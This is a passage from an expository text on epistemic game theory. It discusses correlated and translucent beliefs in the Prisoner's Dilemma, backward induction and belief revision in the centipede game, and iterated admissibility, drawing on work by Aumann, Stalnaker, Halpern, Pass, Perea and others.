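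False beliefs create a similar limit. Liu calls a world a blind spot for Ann if she does not consider it possible at any world in the model. A theorist can include a blind spot in a model of Ann, but Ann cannot include one in her own model, because she would then be considering that world possible.

The puzzle doesn't arise for players with partitions, because they have both kinds of introspection. Aumann's models add worlds that specify everything, including each player's action, information and beliefs at all levels. Liu doubts that any finite person could grasp such a description, and asks how a player would come to know the structure of her own information. This question matters if Ann is to use the model herself, but an observer can use it without an answer, because the model only has to describe Ann correctly.

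### Beliefs that link one's choice to the other's

So far, Ann's conjecture has stayed the same whichever strategy she considered. The proof of the elimination theorem relies on this assumption. Johansen's second postulate may tempt her to drop it, on the grounds that if Bob is rational in the same way and faces the same problem, perhaps he will do whatever she does.

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows what is at stake:

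| | cooperate | defect |
|---|---|---|
| **cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives Ann one unit more than cooperating whatever Bob does, so defection strictly dominates cooperation. But suppose she thinks Bob will match her choice with probability p, whichever choice she makes. She then expects 3p from cooperating and p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 3p from defecting. Cooperation has the higher expected utility when 3p > 4 − 3p, which holds when p > 2/3. If p is 0.9, for example, she expects 2.7 from cooperating and 1.3 from defecting.

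Causal decision theorists object that this calculation treats evidence as if it were influence. Ann's cooperation may be a sign that Bob is cooperating too, but if he decides in another room, it does not cause him to cooperate. She should therefore use the same probability b that he cooperates for both of her options. Cooperating is then worth 3b and defecting 4b + (1 − b) = 3b + 1, so defecting is better by 1 for every b. David Lewis argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) that two prisoners who think alike face Newcomb's problem, in which a person chooses after a reliable predictor has acted on a forecast of that choice.

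A defender of the first calculation can reply that people who cooperate in such situations get 2.7 on average and people who defect get 1.3. The causal theorist can accept these averages. The cooperators did better because most of them faced other cooperators, and each would have got one unit more by defecting.

Levi's thesis matters here because Ann's value for b may depend on what she expects to do herself. If she thinks Bob will match her choice with probability p, and gives her own cooperation a probability of a, then b = pa + (1 − p)(1 − a). This makes no difference to her choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defection is better whatever b is. But it can change her choice in the earlier coordination game, where both players get 2 if both choose high and 1 if both choose low. If p = 0.9, the causal calculation favours high when Ann thinks she is at least 29 per cent likely to choose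 high, and low otherwise. Someone who accepts Levi's thesis has to find b another way.

The players' choices can also be linked causally. In *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (2013), Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass drop the usual assumption that players are opaque to one another. A translucent player believes that if she changed her strategy, the others might notice, perhaps from her face or voice, and change theirs. For each world and each alternative strategy, the model specifies the closest world where the player uses that strategy, and the others may act differently there. She is rational if she would not expect to gain by switching, taking their responses into account.

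Suppose Ann plans to cooperate and is certain that Bob does too. If she decided to defect, Bob would detect it with probability q and defect as well. She expects a payoff of 3 if she keeps to her plan and 4(1 − q) + q = 4 − 3q if she switches, so cooperating is rational for her if q is at least 1/3. The threshold is lower than 2/3 because she is already certain that Bob cooperates if she does.

Halpern and Pass also replace common belief in rationality with the assumption that everyone is rational, that each player believes the others would remain rational even if she switched strategies, and so on through all higher levels. The strategies consistent with this assumption are those that survive repeated removal of minimax dominated strategies. One strategy minimax dominates another if its worst payoff is higher than the other's best payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the worst payoff from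 defecting is 1 and the best from cooperating is 3, so cooperation survives. In the running example, Bob gets at least 1 from l and at most 0 from r, so r is removed first. Ann then gets at least 1 from x and at most 0 from z, so z is removed next. The same four profiles remain as without translucency.

The causal objection does not apply directly to translucent players, since Ann believes that her switching would cause Bob to switch. Another objection is that they are not playing the game in the matrix. If Bob can respond to signs of what Ann is about to do, he has learned something about her move, so the moves are not simultaneous. A full description of the game would include the signal and Bob's possible responses, and unconditional defection might no longer be dominant. Halpern and Pass keep the original matrix and represent the possible signal in the players' beliefs, which is convenient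 when nobody can say exactly how a change of plan would show. But if Ann and Bob are in separate rooms and nothing can pass between them, Ann's belief that Bob would notice her defection is false, and it can make her cooperate only while she holds it.

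## Predicting choices when players move in turn

Up to now, Bob has had to choose without seeing what Ann did. If he moves after her and sees her move, he no longer has to predict it. But she may move again later, and the move he saw is evidence about what she will do. An observer therefore needs to know what each player would believe after every possible move, including moves that nobody expected.

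### Game trees and backward induction

A game tree shows who moves when. Each position in the tree belongs to one player, each branch from it is an action, and each endpoint gives the players' payoffs. In a game of perfect information, the players move one at a time and see every earlier move.

The usual example is the centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981. In a three-move version, Ann moves first, then Bob, then Ann again, and at each move the player can stop the game or continue. The payoffs depend on where the game ends:

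| Ann stops at her first move | Bob stops | Ann stops at her second move | Nobody stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 1, 4 | 4, 3 | 3, 6 |

A strategy is still a complete plan, so it covers every position where the player might have to move, even those the plan itself prevents play from reaching. One of Ann's four strategies is to stop at her first move and continue at her second. She will never carry out the second part of this plan, but it matters because Bob's best action depends on what he thinks she would do after him, and her first move depends on what she thinks he would do.

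Backward induction works from the end of the tree to the beginning. At her second move, Ann gets 4 from stopping and 3 from continuing, so she stops. Bob would therefore get 3 from continuing, less than the 4 he gets from stopping, so he stops. Ann would therefore get 1 from continuing at her first move, less than the 2 she gets from stopping, so she stops at once. Ann ends up with 2 and Bob with 1, although both would have got more if play had reached Ann's second move, whatever she did there.

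The procedure picks exactly one action at each position if the player to move is never indifferent between two outcomes that play can still reach. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) calls such games "without relevant ties". All the perfect-information games below meet this condition.

The resulting plans form a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a concept due to Reinhard Selten. A subgame is the part of the game that begins at some position, and a strategy profile is subgame-perfect if it is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. Suppose Ann plans to stop at her first move but continue at her second, while Bob plans to stop. This is a Nash equilibrium of the whole game, because Ann would get 1 instead of 2 by continuing at her first move, and Bob gets 1 whatever he plans. But it is not subgame-perfect, because Ann would gain by stopping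 in the subgame that begins at her second move.

### The beliefs behind each step

Each step of the argument needs more assumptions than the one before:

| Prediction | What the observer assumes |
|---|---|
| Ann would stop at her second move | Ann is rational there |
| Bob would stop | Bob is rational, and after seeing Ann continue he believes that she will be rational at her second move |
| Ann stops at her first move | Ann is rational, and she believes that Bob would be rational and would have the belief in the row above |

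These beliefs need not be certain. If Bob gives probability q to Ann continuing at her second move, he expects 3(1 − q) + 6q = 3 + 3q from continuing, so he stops if q is below 1/3. If Ann gives probability p to Bob continuing, she expects 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p from continuing now and stopping later, so she stops at once if p is below 1/3.

Predicting play in longer games requires more levels of belief. Fitting's *Reasoning About Games* formalises a five-move version in a logic of knowledge and action. Stopping at the fourth move gives payoffs of (3, 6), stopping at the fifth gives (6, 5), and never stopping gives (5, 8). By the same argument, Ann stops at once, but the argument now takes two more steps and so requires two more levels of belief.

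This argument resembles the iterated elimination of earlier sections, where each round needed one more order of belief and the players held all these beliefs when they chose. It differs because it relies on what Bob would believe after Ann continued, even though it concludes that she will not continue.

### A surprise that rationality excludes

Suppose Bob knows everything the last row of the table assumes about Ann. He can then work out that she will stop at her first move, so if she continues, something he thought he knew is false. Cristina Bicchieri and Philip Reny raised this objection in 1988. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the backward argument works with the levels of knowledge in the table but fails if we add another level.

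Bob could explain the surprise by supposing that Ann made a mistake, that she doubts he is rational, or that she doubts he trusts her to be rational later. Pacuit and Roy's lecture notes *Epistemic Game Theory* (2012) point out that whichever explanation is right, the players do not have common knowledge of rationality. If Bob thinks Ann made a mistake, he may expect another one. If he thinks it more than 1/3 likely that she will continue again, he should continue too. But if Ann foresaw this reaction, she was not mistaken to continue.

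Reny later argued that common knowledge of rationality can hold at every position only in trivial games, where play that follows backward induction reaches every position.

One response is to assume common belief in rationality only at the start of the game. This avoids the contradiction, but it no longer predicts that Ann will stop. Suppose Bob is certain at the start that Ann will stop at once, but if she continued, he would conclude that she always continues. His plan to continue is rational, because he would then expect 6 instead of 4. Ann knows how he would react, so it is also rational for her to continue and plan to take 4 at her second move.

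They can also have common belief in rationality at the start. Bob may initially think that Ann is rational and expects him to stop, because she thinks he would trust her to take the 4. He is wrong about her beliefs, but he does not think her irrational until she surprises him. Common belief at the start does not restrict what he believes after an event he gave probability zero, so to predict his choice, an observer must assume something about how he would revise his beliefs.

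### Describing how beliefs change

A player who sees a move he considered unlikely but possible can update his beliefs with ordinary conditional probability. Suppose Bob gives a probability of 0.8 to Ann stopping at once, 0.15 to her continuing and then stopping, and 0.05 to her continuing twice. When she continues, he divides the last two probabilities by their sum, 0.2, and gets 0.75 and 0.25. His expected payoff from continuing is now 3 × 0.75 + 6 × 0.25 = 3.75, so he stops and takes 4. If he had been certain that Ann would stop at once, the sum would have been 0 and the conditional probabilities would have been undefined.

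Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2002), in *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning*, avoid this problem by giving each player a conditional probability system. This is a separate probability distribution for each position that play might reach, subject to two rules. The player must be certain of what has happened so far, and if A is part of B and B is part of C, then

P(A | B) × P(B | C) = P(A | C).

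The second rule is ordinary conditioning if B had positive probability. If B had probability zero, both sides of the rule are zero, so it doesn't constrain the new beliefs. A player is rational if, at each position their strategy allows play to reach, that strategy is best given the beliefs they hold there.

Logicians often use plausibility orderings instead, like that of Baltag and Smets described earlier, in which a surprised player falls back on the most plausible of the remaining worlds. Suppose Bob ranks the world where Ann stops at once as most plausible, but she continues. He will stop at his move if the next world in his ranking is one where she continues and then stops, and he will continue if it is one where she continues twice. Bob's initial beliefs are the same under both rankings, so an observer who knew only those beliefs could not tell which ranking he had.

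Stalnaker's approach uses a selection function. For each world w and position v, it picks a world f(w, v), the closest one to w in which play reaches v. The players' information cells at f(w, v) then show what they would know there. Stalnaker imposes three conditions:

- Play reaches v in f(w, v).
- If play already reaches v in w, then f(w, v) is w itself.
- From v onwards, the players' plans in f(w, v) are the same as in w.

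The third condition keeps fixed what the players would do after the surprise, but not what they know about one another's plans.

### Stalnaker's example

Stalnaker used such a model to argue that common knowledge of rationality does not imply backward induction. Halpern's version of the example has the same order of moves as the centipede game but different payoffs:

| Ann stops at her first move | Bob stops | Ann stops at her second move | Nobody stops |
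|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

Ann continues at her second move because she prefers 3 to 0. Bob therefore continues because he prefers 3 to 1, and Ann continues at her first move because she prefers 3 to 2. So by backward induction, both players always continue and each gets 3.

The model has five worlds:

| World | Ann's first move | Bob's move | Ann's second move | What Bob knows |
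|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | stop | stop | continue | that the world is w1 |
| w2 | continue | stop | continue | that it is w2 or w3 |
| w3 | continue | stop | stop | that it is w2 or w3 |
| w4 | continue | continue | continue | that it is w4 |
| w5 | continue | continue | stop | that it is w5 |

Ann always knows which world is actual. Suppose it is w1, where she stops at once and both get 2. The three conditions determine what would have happened otherwise. The closest world where play reaches Bob's move is w2, the only one that reaches it and keeps both players' later plans. The closest world where play reaches Ann's second move is w4. We can now check each choice, counting it as irrational only if the player knows that another would be better:

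- At her first move, Ann knows that Bob would stop. Continuing would give her 1, so she is right to stop and take 2.
- At Bob's move, the world would be w2. He would consider w3 possible, where continuing gives him 0, so he would not know that continuing is better than stopping.
- At her second move, the world would be w4, where Ann takes 3 instead of 0.

Both players are therefore rational at every position. Since both know that the world is w1, their rationality is common knowledge, but the outcome is not the one backward induction predicts.

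The example depends on what Bob would learn if Ann surprised him by continuing at her first move. In w1 he knows that she would continue at her second move, but in w2 he no longer knows this, because he has seen her give up 2 when she knew that he would stop and leave her with 1. She has made one mistake and may make another. If he maximised expected utility, stopping would be best for him only if he gave a probability q of at least 2/3 to her stopping at her second move, since continuing is worth 3(1 − q) to him.

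### Aumann's theorem

Aumann's *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) proves that in any game of perfect information without relevant ties, common knowledge of rationality implies the backward-induction outcome. This theorem seems to contradict the example above.

Aumann also requires players to be rational at positions that play does not reach, but he judges them by what they know in the actual world. In w1, Bob knows that Ann would continue at her second move. Given this, continuing would give him 3 and stopping only 1, so his plan to stop is irrational. The players therefore do not have common knowledge of rationality in Aumann's sense in w1, so the example does not contradict his theorem.

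The theorem's proof works backward from the last moves. At a last move, a rational player chooses the action with the higher payoff. Because rationality is common knowledge, the player who moves just before knows this and chooses the best reply. The same reasoning applies at each earlier move. This reasoning works because a player's knowledge about later moves stays the same at every position, whether or not play reaches it.

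The two results therefore differ in what they hold fixed when we ask whether Bob would be rational at a position that play does not reach. Both hold the players' later plans fixed. Aumann also holds fixed what Bob knows about those plans, while Stalnaker lets a surprise change it. Halpern made the difference precise with a fourth condition on selection functions. It requires Bob to have already considered possible any continuation of the game that he would consider possible after the surprise. The example violates this condition, because in w2 Bob considers it possible that Ann will stop at her second move, which he had excluded in w1. Pacuit and Roy give Halpern's proof that, with all four conditions, common knowledge of rationality implies backward induction.

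Stalnaker's test is a more convincing account of what Bob would do if he saw Ann continue, because Bob would choose with the beliefs he had at that moment. Binmore, who had questioned backward induction in 1987, later wrote that he thought most theorists accepted this point. In his view, rational players would not necessarily keep to their backward-induction plans after someone had departed from them. Some philosophers interpret Aumann's model as a description of what the players know about one another's plans before the game starts, not of how they would react to a surprise.

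### Avoiding unreached positions

Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, shows that for this game one can predict the outcome without settling the dispute. He assumes common knowledge at the start that the players will be rational at every position that play reaches, and assumes nothing about their rationality at other positions.

If play reached Ann's second move, she would stop. Bob would have known this when he chose to continue, so he would have knowingly taken 3 instead of 4. That would have been irrational, so play never gets past Bob's move. If play reached Bob's move, he would stop. Ann would have known this when she chose to continue, so she would have knowingly taken 1 instead of 2. That would also have been irrational, so play ends at her first move. The argument does not depend on what Bob would think after a surprise.

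But the argument does depend on when we judge a choice. Aumann gives an example with three worlds:

| World | Ann's plan | Bob's plan |
|---|---|---|
| α | continue, then stop | continue |
| β | stop, then continue | continue |
| γ | stop, then continue | stop |

At the start, Ann can distinguish α from the other two worlds, and Bob can distinguish γ from the other two. In α, both continue and Ann then takes 4. Bob's plan to continue is not irrational given what he knows at the start, because the world could be β, where Ann would continue after him and he would get 6. But in β she stops at once, so when he sees her continue, he knows that the world is α. He then knows that she will stop at her second move and that he should stop before she does. Aumann therefore judges each choice by what the player knows when making it.

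The result also requires knowledge rather than belief. In the earlier case where Ann continues, Bob was certain at the start that she would stop, but he was wrong. The result does not extend to all games either. In Halpern's example, play in w1 reaches only Ann's first move, where she is rational, so the same assumption allows both players to end up with 2.

### Believing only in future rationality

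Each backward step depends on whether a player expects rational choices at later positions. Balkenborg and Winter prove a precise version of this in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, for games in which a different player acts at each position. In Aumann's framework, which they use, each player must know that the players at later positions are rational but need not know that the players at earlier positions were.

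Perea (2014), in *Belief in the opponents' future rationality*, turns this idea into a policy for revising beliefs, called common belief in future rationality. At every position, a player believes that the others will choose rationally from then on, that the others believe the same about their own opponents, and so on.

In the centipede game, Bob would expect Ann to take the 4 at her second move, so he would stop. He would not try to explain why she had continued. This avoids Bicchieri and Reny's objection, because he does not have to believe that her earlier move was rational. In Halpern's game, he would expect her to take the 3 at her second move, so he would continue. Ann would expect him to continue, so she would continue too. Common belief in future rationality leads to the backward-induction plans in every perfect-information game without relevant ties.

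Its weakness is that players learn nothing about one another's rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the policy as acceptable after one surprise but less plausible after many. If Ann continued twenty times in a centipede game with a hundred moves, Bob would still have to be certain that she would stop at her next move, even though he had been wrong about this every time before.

### Explaining moves as rational where possible

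Under Battigalli and Siniscalchi's policy, players reason about past moves as well as future ones. A player strongly believes something if she is certain of it at the start and at every later position consistent with it. Battigalli and Siniscalchi compare such a belief to a "working hypothesis", which the player gives up only when the evidence refutes it.

Suppose Bob strongly believes that Ann is rational. When she continues in the centipede game, he still believes this, because a rational player could continue if she thought it more than 1/3 likely that he would continue too. He concludes that she was wrong about him. He expects a rational Ann to take the 4 at her second move, so he stops. He would also stop under Perea's policy, but for a different reason.

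This reasoning, from a past move to its purpose and from that purpose to the next move, is called forward induction. Its full assumption is rationality and common strong belief in rationality. Bob strongly believes that Ann is rational. He also strongly believes that she both is rational and strongly believes that he is rational, and so on. If an unexpected move contradicts one of these hypotheses, he falls back on the most demanding one that still fits what he has seen.

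In Halpern's game, Ann's first decision to continue makes sense if she expects Bob to continue. So Bob, unlike in w2, would not treat it as a mistake, and he would expect her to take the 3. More generally, Battigalli and Siniscalchi show that common strong belief in rationality leads to the backward-induction outcome in perfect-information games without ties. But the players' plans for positions they do not reach may differ from those of backward induction.

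### Two games where the policies differ

The difference can affect the outcome if some moves are simultaneous. In a game that Siniscalchi (2022) uses, Ann first decides whether to cancel her day out with Bob. If she cancels, both get 2. If she doesn't, they play a version of the Battle of the Sexes from the previous section:

| | board game | hike |
|---|---|---|
| **board game** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **hike** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

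Under common belief in future rationality, Bob treats the matrix as a new game, in which each activity is rational for a player who expects the other to choose it. So Bob may expect Ann to hike, and hike himself. If Ann thinks this likely, she cancels. If she thinks it at least 2/3 likely that he will choose the board game, she can rationally choose it too, since 3 × 2/3 = 2. Ann may therefore cancel, meet Bob at the board game, or wait there while he hikes.

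Under strong belief, Bob first asks why Ann did not cancel. Hiking would give her at most 1, while cancelling would have given her 2. So if she is rational, she must intend to choose the board game. Bob therefore chooses it too, although he would prefer to meet on the hike. If Ann expects him to reason this way, she goes ahead and gets 3. The only outcome left is that they meet at the board game.

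The policies can even give Bob opposite advice. In Perea (2010), in *Backward Induction versus Forward Induction Reasoning*, one player can end the game immediately, which pays 3 to that player and 0 to the other, or enter a game with simultaneous moves. The following payoffs fit Perea's description, with Ann as the first player:

| | e | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| **c** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **d** | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 4, 0 |

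Bob's choice g is strictly dominated. If Ann believes he is rational, she expects at most 2 from entering, so she ends the game and takes 3. Both policies predict this, but they differ on what Bob would do if she entered.

If Bob looks only ahead, he believes that Ann still expects him to avoid g. Her best action is then c, so he chooses e. If he instead considers why she entered, he sees that she could get more than 3 only by choosing d while he chooses g. Entering to play d is worth 1 + 3p to her if she gives g probability p, so she must have thought g at least 2/3 likely. Bob concludes that she will choose d, so he chooses f.

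This game also shows why strong belief has to apply to each level separately. When Ann enters, Bob can no longer believe both that she is rational and that she thinks he is rational. If he had strongly believed only the two claims together, he could now believe anything about her. He chooses f because he also strongly believes that she is rational, and her move is consistent with that.

### Choosing between the policies

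Which policy Bob should use depends on why Ann surprised him. If she pressed the wrong button, Bob learns nothing from her move about what she intends to do next, and he should look only ahead. If she deliberately gave up a sure payoff, it makes more sense for him to ask what she hoped to gain. If she is careless, he should allow for further mistakes, as he does in Stalnaker's example. Neither policy lets him do this, because both make him certain that she will choose rationally from now on.

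Bob will often be unsure which of these is true, and his choice may depend on probabilities that neither policy supplies. In the game with the cancelled day out, let m be the probability he gives to Ann having gone ahead by accident and now heading for the hike, and 1 − m the probability that she went ahead on purpose and will choose the board game. His expected payoff is 3m from the hike and 1 − m from the board game, so he should hike if m is above 1/4. Even if he is 70 per cent confident in the forward-induction story, m is 0.3 and he should hike.

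Strong belief also depends on which beliefs Bob can imagine Ann having. Suppose that by local custom the couple always does what Bob wants, and the model contains no type of Ann who expects him to choose the board game. Then going ahead is irrational for every type of Ann in the model. If she went ahead, Bob could not explain it as a rational move, so he could expect her to choose the hike and choose it himself. Ann therefore cancels, which is consistent with rationality and common strong belief in rationality within the model.

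To exclude such cases, Battigalli and Siniscalchi use models that contain every possible hierarchy of conditional beliefs. *Forward induction reasoning revisited* (Battigalli and Friedenberg, 2012) instead covers all type structures, and characterises the predictions that the assumption can yield across them by a solution concept called extensive-form best response sets. An observer who knows about the custom should prefer a model that includes it, even though the prediction is then less precise.

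Aumann himself later favoured strong belief. According to *King of the Hill* (2016), he and Itai Arieli argued in 2015 that backward-induction reasoning applies only to "simple games", in which each player moves once. In such a game, a player who makes a surprising move will not move again, so nobody has to decide whether that player can still be trusted. In the centipede game, Ann moves again, and Bob has to decide what to infer from her first move about her second.

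## Cautious players and the limits of belief models

A player who gave a move probability zero has no ordinary way to update his beliefs when it happens. One remedy is to assume that players are cautious, meaning that they give every choice open to the others a positive probability, however small. In some games, though, this assumption is inconsistent with common knowledge of rationality. Some repairs also require a model that contains every belief a player might hold, and such a model does not always exist.

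### Weak dominance

One strategy weakly dominates another if it does at least as well against every combination of the other players' choices and better against at least one. A strategy is admissible if no pure or mixed strategy weakly dominates it. Pearce proved that a strategy is admissible exactly when it is a best response to some conjecture that gives every such combination a positive probability. A rational and cautious player therefore chooses only admissible strategies.

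The trouble already appears in a game with two strategies each:

| | l | r |
|---|---|---|
| **u** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **d** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

If Ann gives r probability p, she expects 1 from u and 1 − p from d. So d is a best response only if she is certain that Bob will play l, and u weakly dominates d. Deleting strictly dominated strategies removes nothing here. If we delete weakly dominated strategies instead, we first remove d. Bob then gets 1 from l and 0 from r, so we remove r next, and only (u, l) remains. This repeated deletion is called iterated admissibility.

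Unlike strict elimination, it can give different results when the order of deletion changes:

| | left | right |
|---|---|---|
| **top** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **middle** | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| **bottom** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Middle weakly dominates both top and bottom. If we delete top first, right weakly dominates left, and Ann ends up with 2. If we delete bottom first, left weakly dominates right, and she ends up with 1. If we delete both at once, Bob gets 1 from either column and we can't predict which he will choose. Because the result depends on the order of deletion, theorists delete every weakly dominated strategy of every player in each round.

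### Samuelson's contradiction

In the two-by-two game, Ann avoids d because Bob might choose r. But by the end of the procedure she is certain that he will choose l. Both u and d then give her a payoff of 1, so she no longer has a reason to avoid d. If she might choose d, Bob may have a reason to choose r, because r is best for him if he thinks d is at least as likely as u. And if he might choose r, Ann should again avoid d.

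According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Larry Samuelson proved in 1992 that no model of this game meets two requirements at once. The players must have common knowledge that nobody chooses a strategy that iterated admissibility deletes, and they must know nothing more, so Bob cannot know which of two equally good strategies Ann will choose.

The difficulty appears when we assume that each player considers possible exactly the choices that are admissible for the other, and then ask which of Bob's choices Ann could consider possible.

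- Suppose she considers only l possible. Then u and d are both admissible for her, so Bob considers both possible. Against these two, l and r are both admissible for him, so Ann should have considered r possible too.
- Suppose she considers r possible, with or without l. Then only u is admissible for her, so Bob considers only u possible. Only l is then admissible for him, so Ann should not have considered r possible.

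The contradiction disappears if the players know a little more. Suppose it is common knowledge that Bob thinks Ann is 70 per cent likely to choose u, perhaps because most people in her position do. Bob then chooses l. Ann is certain that he will, and she may choose either row. She is still cautious in a weaker sense, because she allows for every choice that is rational for Bob. But this weaker caution does not rule out d, and the 70 per cent figure does not follow from the players' rationality.

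With three players, even this weaker caution can lead to a contradiction. Cubitt and Sugden (2014), in *Common reasoning in games*, describe three guests in an isolated hotel, each of whom can eat in the restaurant or in his room. Tom wants to avoid Dick, Dick wants to avoid Harry, and Harry wants to avoid Tom. A guest gets 0 if he meets the person he is avoiding and 1 otherwise, so eating in the restaurant is rational only if he is certain he won't meet that person there.

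Suppose going to the restaurant is rational for Tom. Harry has to allow for this, so he stays in his room. Dick is then certain not to meet Harry, so going to the restaurant is rational for Dick. But Tom has to allow for that, so going is not rational for Tom. If we suppose instead that going is not rational for Tom, the same steps lead to the conclusion that it is. Cubitt and Sugden prove that this game has no model of Aumann's kind in which the players are cautious in the weaker sense and treat the others' choices as independent.

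### One round of caution

The contradiction in the two-by-two game arises only if Ann is completely certain of l. If she is only 99.9 per cent certain, her expected payoff is 1 from u and 0.999 from d, so she still has a reason to choose u. Bob can likewise be almost certain of u and choose l.

In 1990 Eddie Dekel and Drew Fudenberg proposed a procedure that fits such small doubts. It deletes weakly dominated strategies in one round, then repeatedly deletes strictly dominated ones. In *Common knowledge of payoff uncertainty in games*, De Bruin (2008) relates the procedure to players who know their own payoffs exactly but one another's only approximately. A small mistake about payoffs can create or break a tie, and so change which strategies are weakly dominated, but a small enough mistake cannot undo strict dominance. In the two-by-two game, the first round deletes d, and strict elimination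 then deletes r.

De Bruin models the uncertainty with knowledge instead of probability and gets a different prediction. Ann knows her own payoffs, so she avoids d. But Bob can't tell whether she gets exactly 1 from (d, l) or slightly more. If she gets more, d is her best response to l, so he can't rule out d and may choose r.

Lorini derives Dekel and Fudenberg's procedure in a logic without numerical probabilities, though in this logic only pure strategies can dominate. A cautious player tests a choice against everything the other player might do, including things she believes he won't do. Common belief that everyone is cautious justifies one round of eliminating weakly dominated strategies, followed by repeated elimination of strictly dominated ones. A second round of weak elimination is justified if there is also common belief that each player strongly believes the others are cautious.

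The second weak round makes a difference in the earlier centipede game, written here as a matrix:

| | Bob stops | Bob continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann stops at once** | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| **Ann continues, then stops** | 1, 4 | 4, 3 |
| **Ann continues twice** | 1, 4 | 3, 6 |

The first round deletes Ann's plan to continue twice. Stopping is then better for Bob if Ann continues once, but if she stops immediately, he gets 1 either way. Stopping therefore only weakly dominates continuing, and strict elimination deletes nothing more. A second round of weak elimination deletes Bob's plan to continue, and Ann then stops immediately, as in backward induction.

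### Beliefs with a fallback

A player can also be certain of something and still have a view about what happens if she is wrong. A lexicographic belief represents this with a list of probability distributions in order of importance. Suppose Ann's first distribution in the two-by-two game gives l probability 1 and her second gives r probability 1. She compares strategies by their expected payoffs under the first distribution and uses the second only to break ties. Her expected payoffs under the two distributions are (1, 1) from u and (1, 0) from d, so she chooses u. If Bob puts u first and d second, his are (1, 0) from l and (0, 1) from r, so he chooses l. Ann considers r infinitely less likely than l, and Bob considers d infinitely less likely than u, but neither player excludes the less likely choice.

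Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler (2008), in *Admissibility in Games*, use such beliefs to analyse iterated admissibility. They point out that if Ann is cautious, and so considers everything possible, she should also consider it possible that Bob is not cautious. She therefore can't be certain that he is. Instead, she assumes that he is rational and cautious, meaning that she considers this infinitely more likely than the alternative.

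Their main result concerns complete type structures, where every possible lexicographic belief about the other player's strategies and types belongs to some type. In such a structure, the strategies that survive m + 1 rounds of iterated admissibility are exactly those that players can choose if they are rational and cautious and assume this of one another up to order m.

In the centipede game, suppose Bob's first hypothesis is that Ann stops at once. If he assumes that she is rational, his second should be that she continues and then stops, and his third that she continues twice, because continuing twice is never rational. Under these hypotheses, in order, stopping gives him payoffs of (1, 4, 4) and continuing gives him (1, 3, 6). The first payoffs are equal and the second is higher for stopping, so he plans to stop. If he reversed the last two hypotheses, he would plan to continue.

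The result does not extend to all orders at once. Brandenburger and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, rationality and common assumption of rationality cannot hold together anywhere in a complete structure that is also continuous, meaning that similar types have similar beliefs. Roughly, Ann would have to rank a Bob who fails at the first order below one who fails only at the second, and so on without end. Because she is cautious, she can't leave out any of these Bobs, so she would need infinitely many distributions, but her list is finite.

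In smaller structures, common assumption of rationality is possible, but the prediction depends on which types are present. If no type of Ann could rationally continue and then stop, Bob has no reason to rank that plan above continuing twice, and he may plan to continue. In *Admissibility and Event-Rationality*, Barelli and Galanis (2010) take the negative result to suggest that iterated admissibility requires players to know something about one another in advance, which would make it a more demanding prediction than strict elimination.

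Others have changed the technical conditions. H. Jerome Keisler and Byung Soo Lee keep completeness but give up continuity. *Forcing Iterated Admissibility in Strategic Belief Models* (2012) weakens completeness, using a technique from set theory called forcing. *Cautious Belief and Iterated Admissibility* (2023) requires players to be cautious only about the others' strategies, not their beliefs.

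### All that a player knows

*A Logical Characterization of Iterated Admissibility* (Halpern and Pass, 2009) adds a condition on what the players don't know, instead of using complete structures or lexicographic beliefs. All Ann knows about Bob's choice is φ if she believes φ and gives positive probability to every choice of his that is consistent with φ.

In the two-by-two game, if all Ann knows is that Bob is rational to a high enough level, she is certain he will play l, which makes u and d equally good for her. The theory still excludes d, but only by requiring her to believe that her own strategy was acceptable at the lower levels. Halpern and Pass (2019), in *A Conceptually Well-Founded Characterization of Iterated Admissibility*, acknowledge that this does not explain why a strategy should stay excluded once the reason for excluding it no longer holds.

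Halpern and Pass's later version gives each player a "plan of retreat". All Ann knows is that Bob is rational to level k, or if not, to level k − 1, and so on. She expects Bob to choose l but considers r possible if she is wrong, so she chooses u. Halpern and Pass prove that a strategy survives k rounds of iterated admissibility exactly when a player who is rational to level k can choose it in some model, which can be finite. They also give a version with ordinary probabilities, in which each belief in the plan needs only a probability close to 1.

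But if at least two players have weakly dominated strategies, no player can be rational to every level at once. At level 1, Ann's main hypothesis includes all of Bob's strategies, while at level 2 it leaves out the weakly dominated ones.

### Modelling the reasoning itself

Cubitt and Sugden argue that the contradictions arise because a model of possible worlds divides strategies into only two groups, those that someone chooses in some world and those that nobody chooses in any world. The model describes what the players know but not how they worked it out. Following David Lewis, Cubitt and Sugden write down axioms and rules of inference that all the players accept and attribute to one another.

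The reasoning starts with no predictions. At each stage, a strategy is permissible if it is best under every conjecture consistent with the results so far, and impermissible if it is best under none. Any other strategy remains unclassified for now. At the next stage, players must give permissible strategies a positive probability and impermissible ones zero. Cubitt and Sugden prove that this procedure never produces a contradiction under any coherent standard of rationality.

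For the three hotel guests, eating in one's room is permissible, but there is never a verdict on the restaurant. This resembles the undecidable decisions described earlier. In the two-by-two game, u is permissible because it is best under every conjecture. Knowing this, Bob must give u some positive probability, but that probability could be large or small, so either l or r might be best for him and no further conclusions follow.

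The table compares the predictions for the two games.

| Method | Two-by-two game | Centipede game |
|---|---|---|
| Strict elimination | any profile | Ann does not continue twice |
| One weak round, then strict elimination | (u, l) | Ann does not continue twice |
| Iterated admissibility | (u, l) | Ann stops at once, and Bob would stop |
| Cubitt and Sugden | u permissible, no verdict on d, l or r | Bob's stopping permissible, Ann's continuing twice impermissible, no verdict on the rest |

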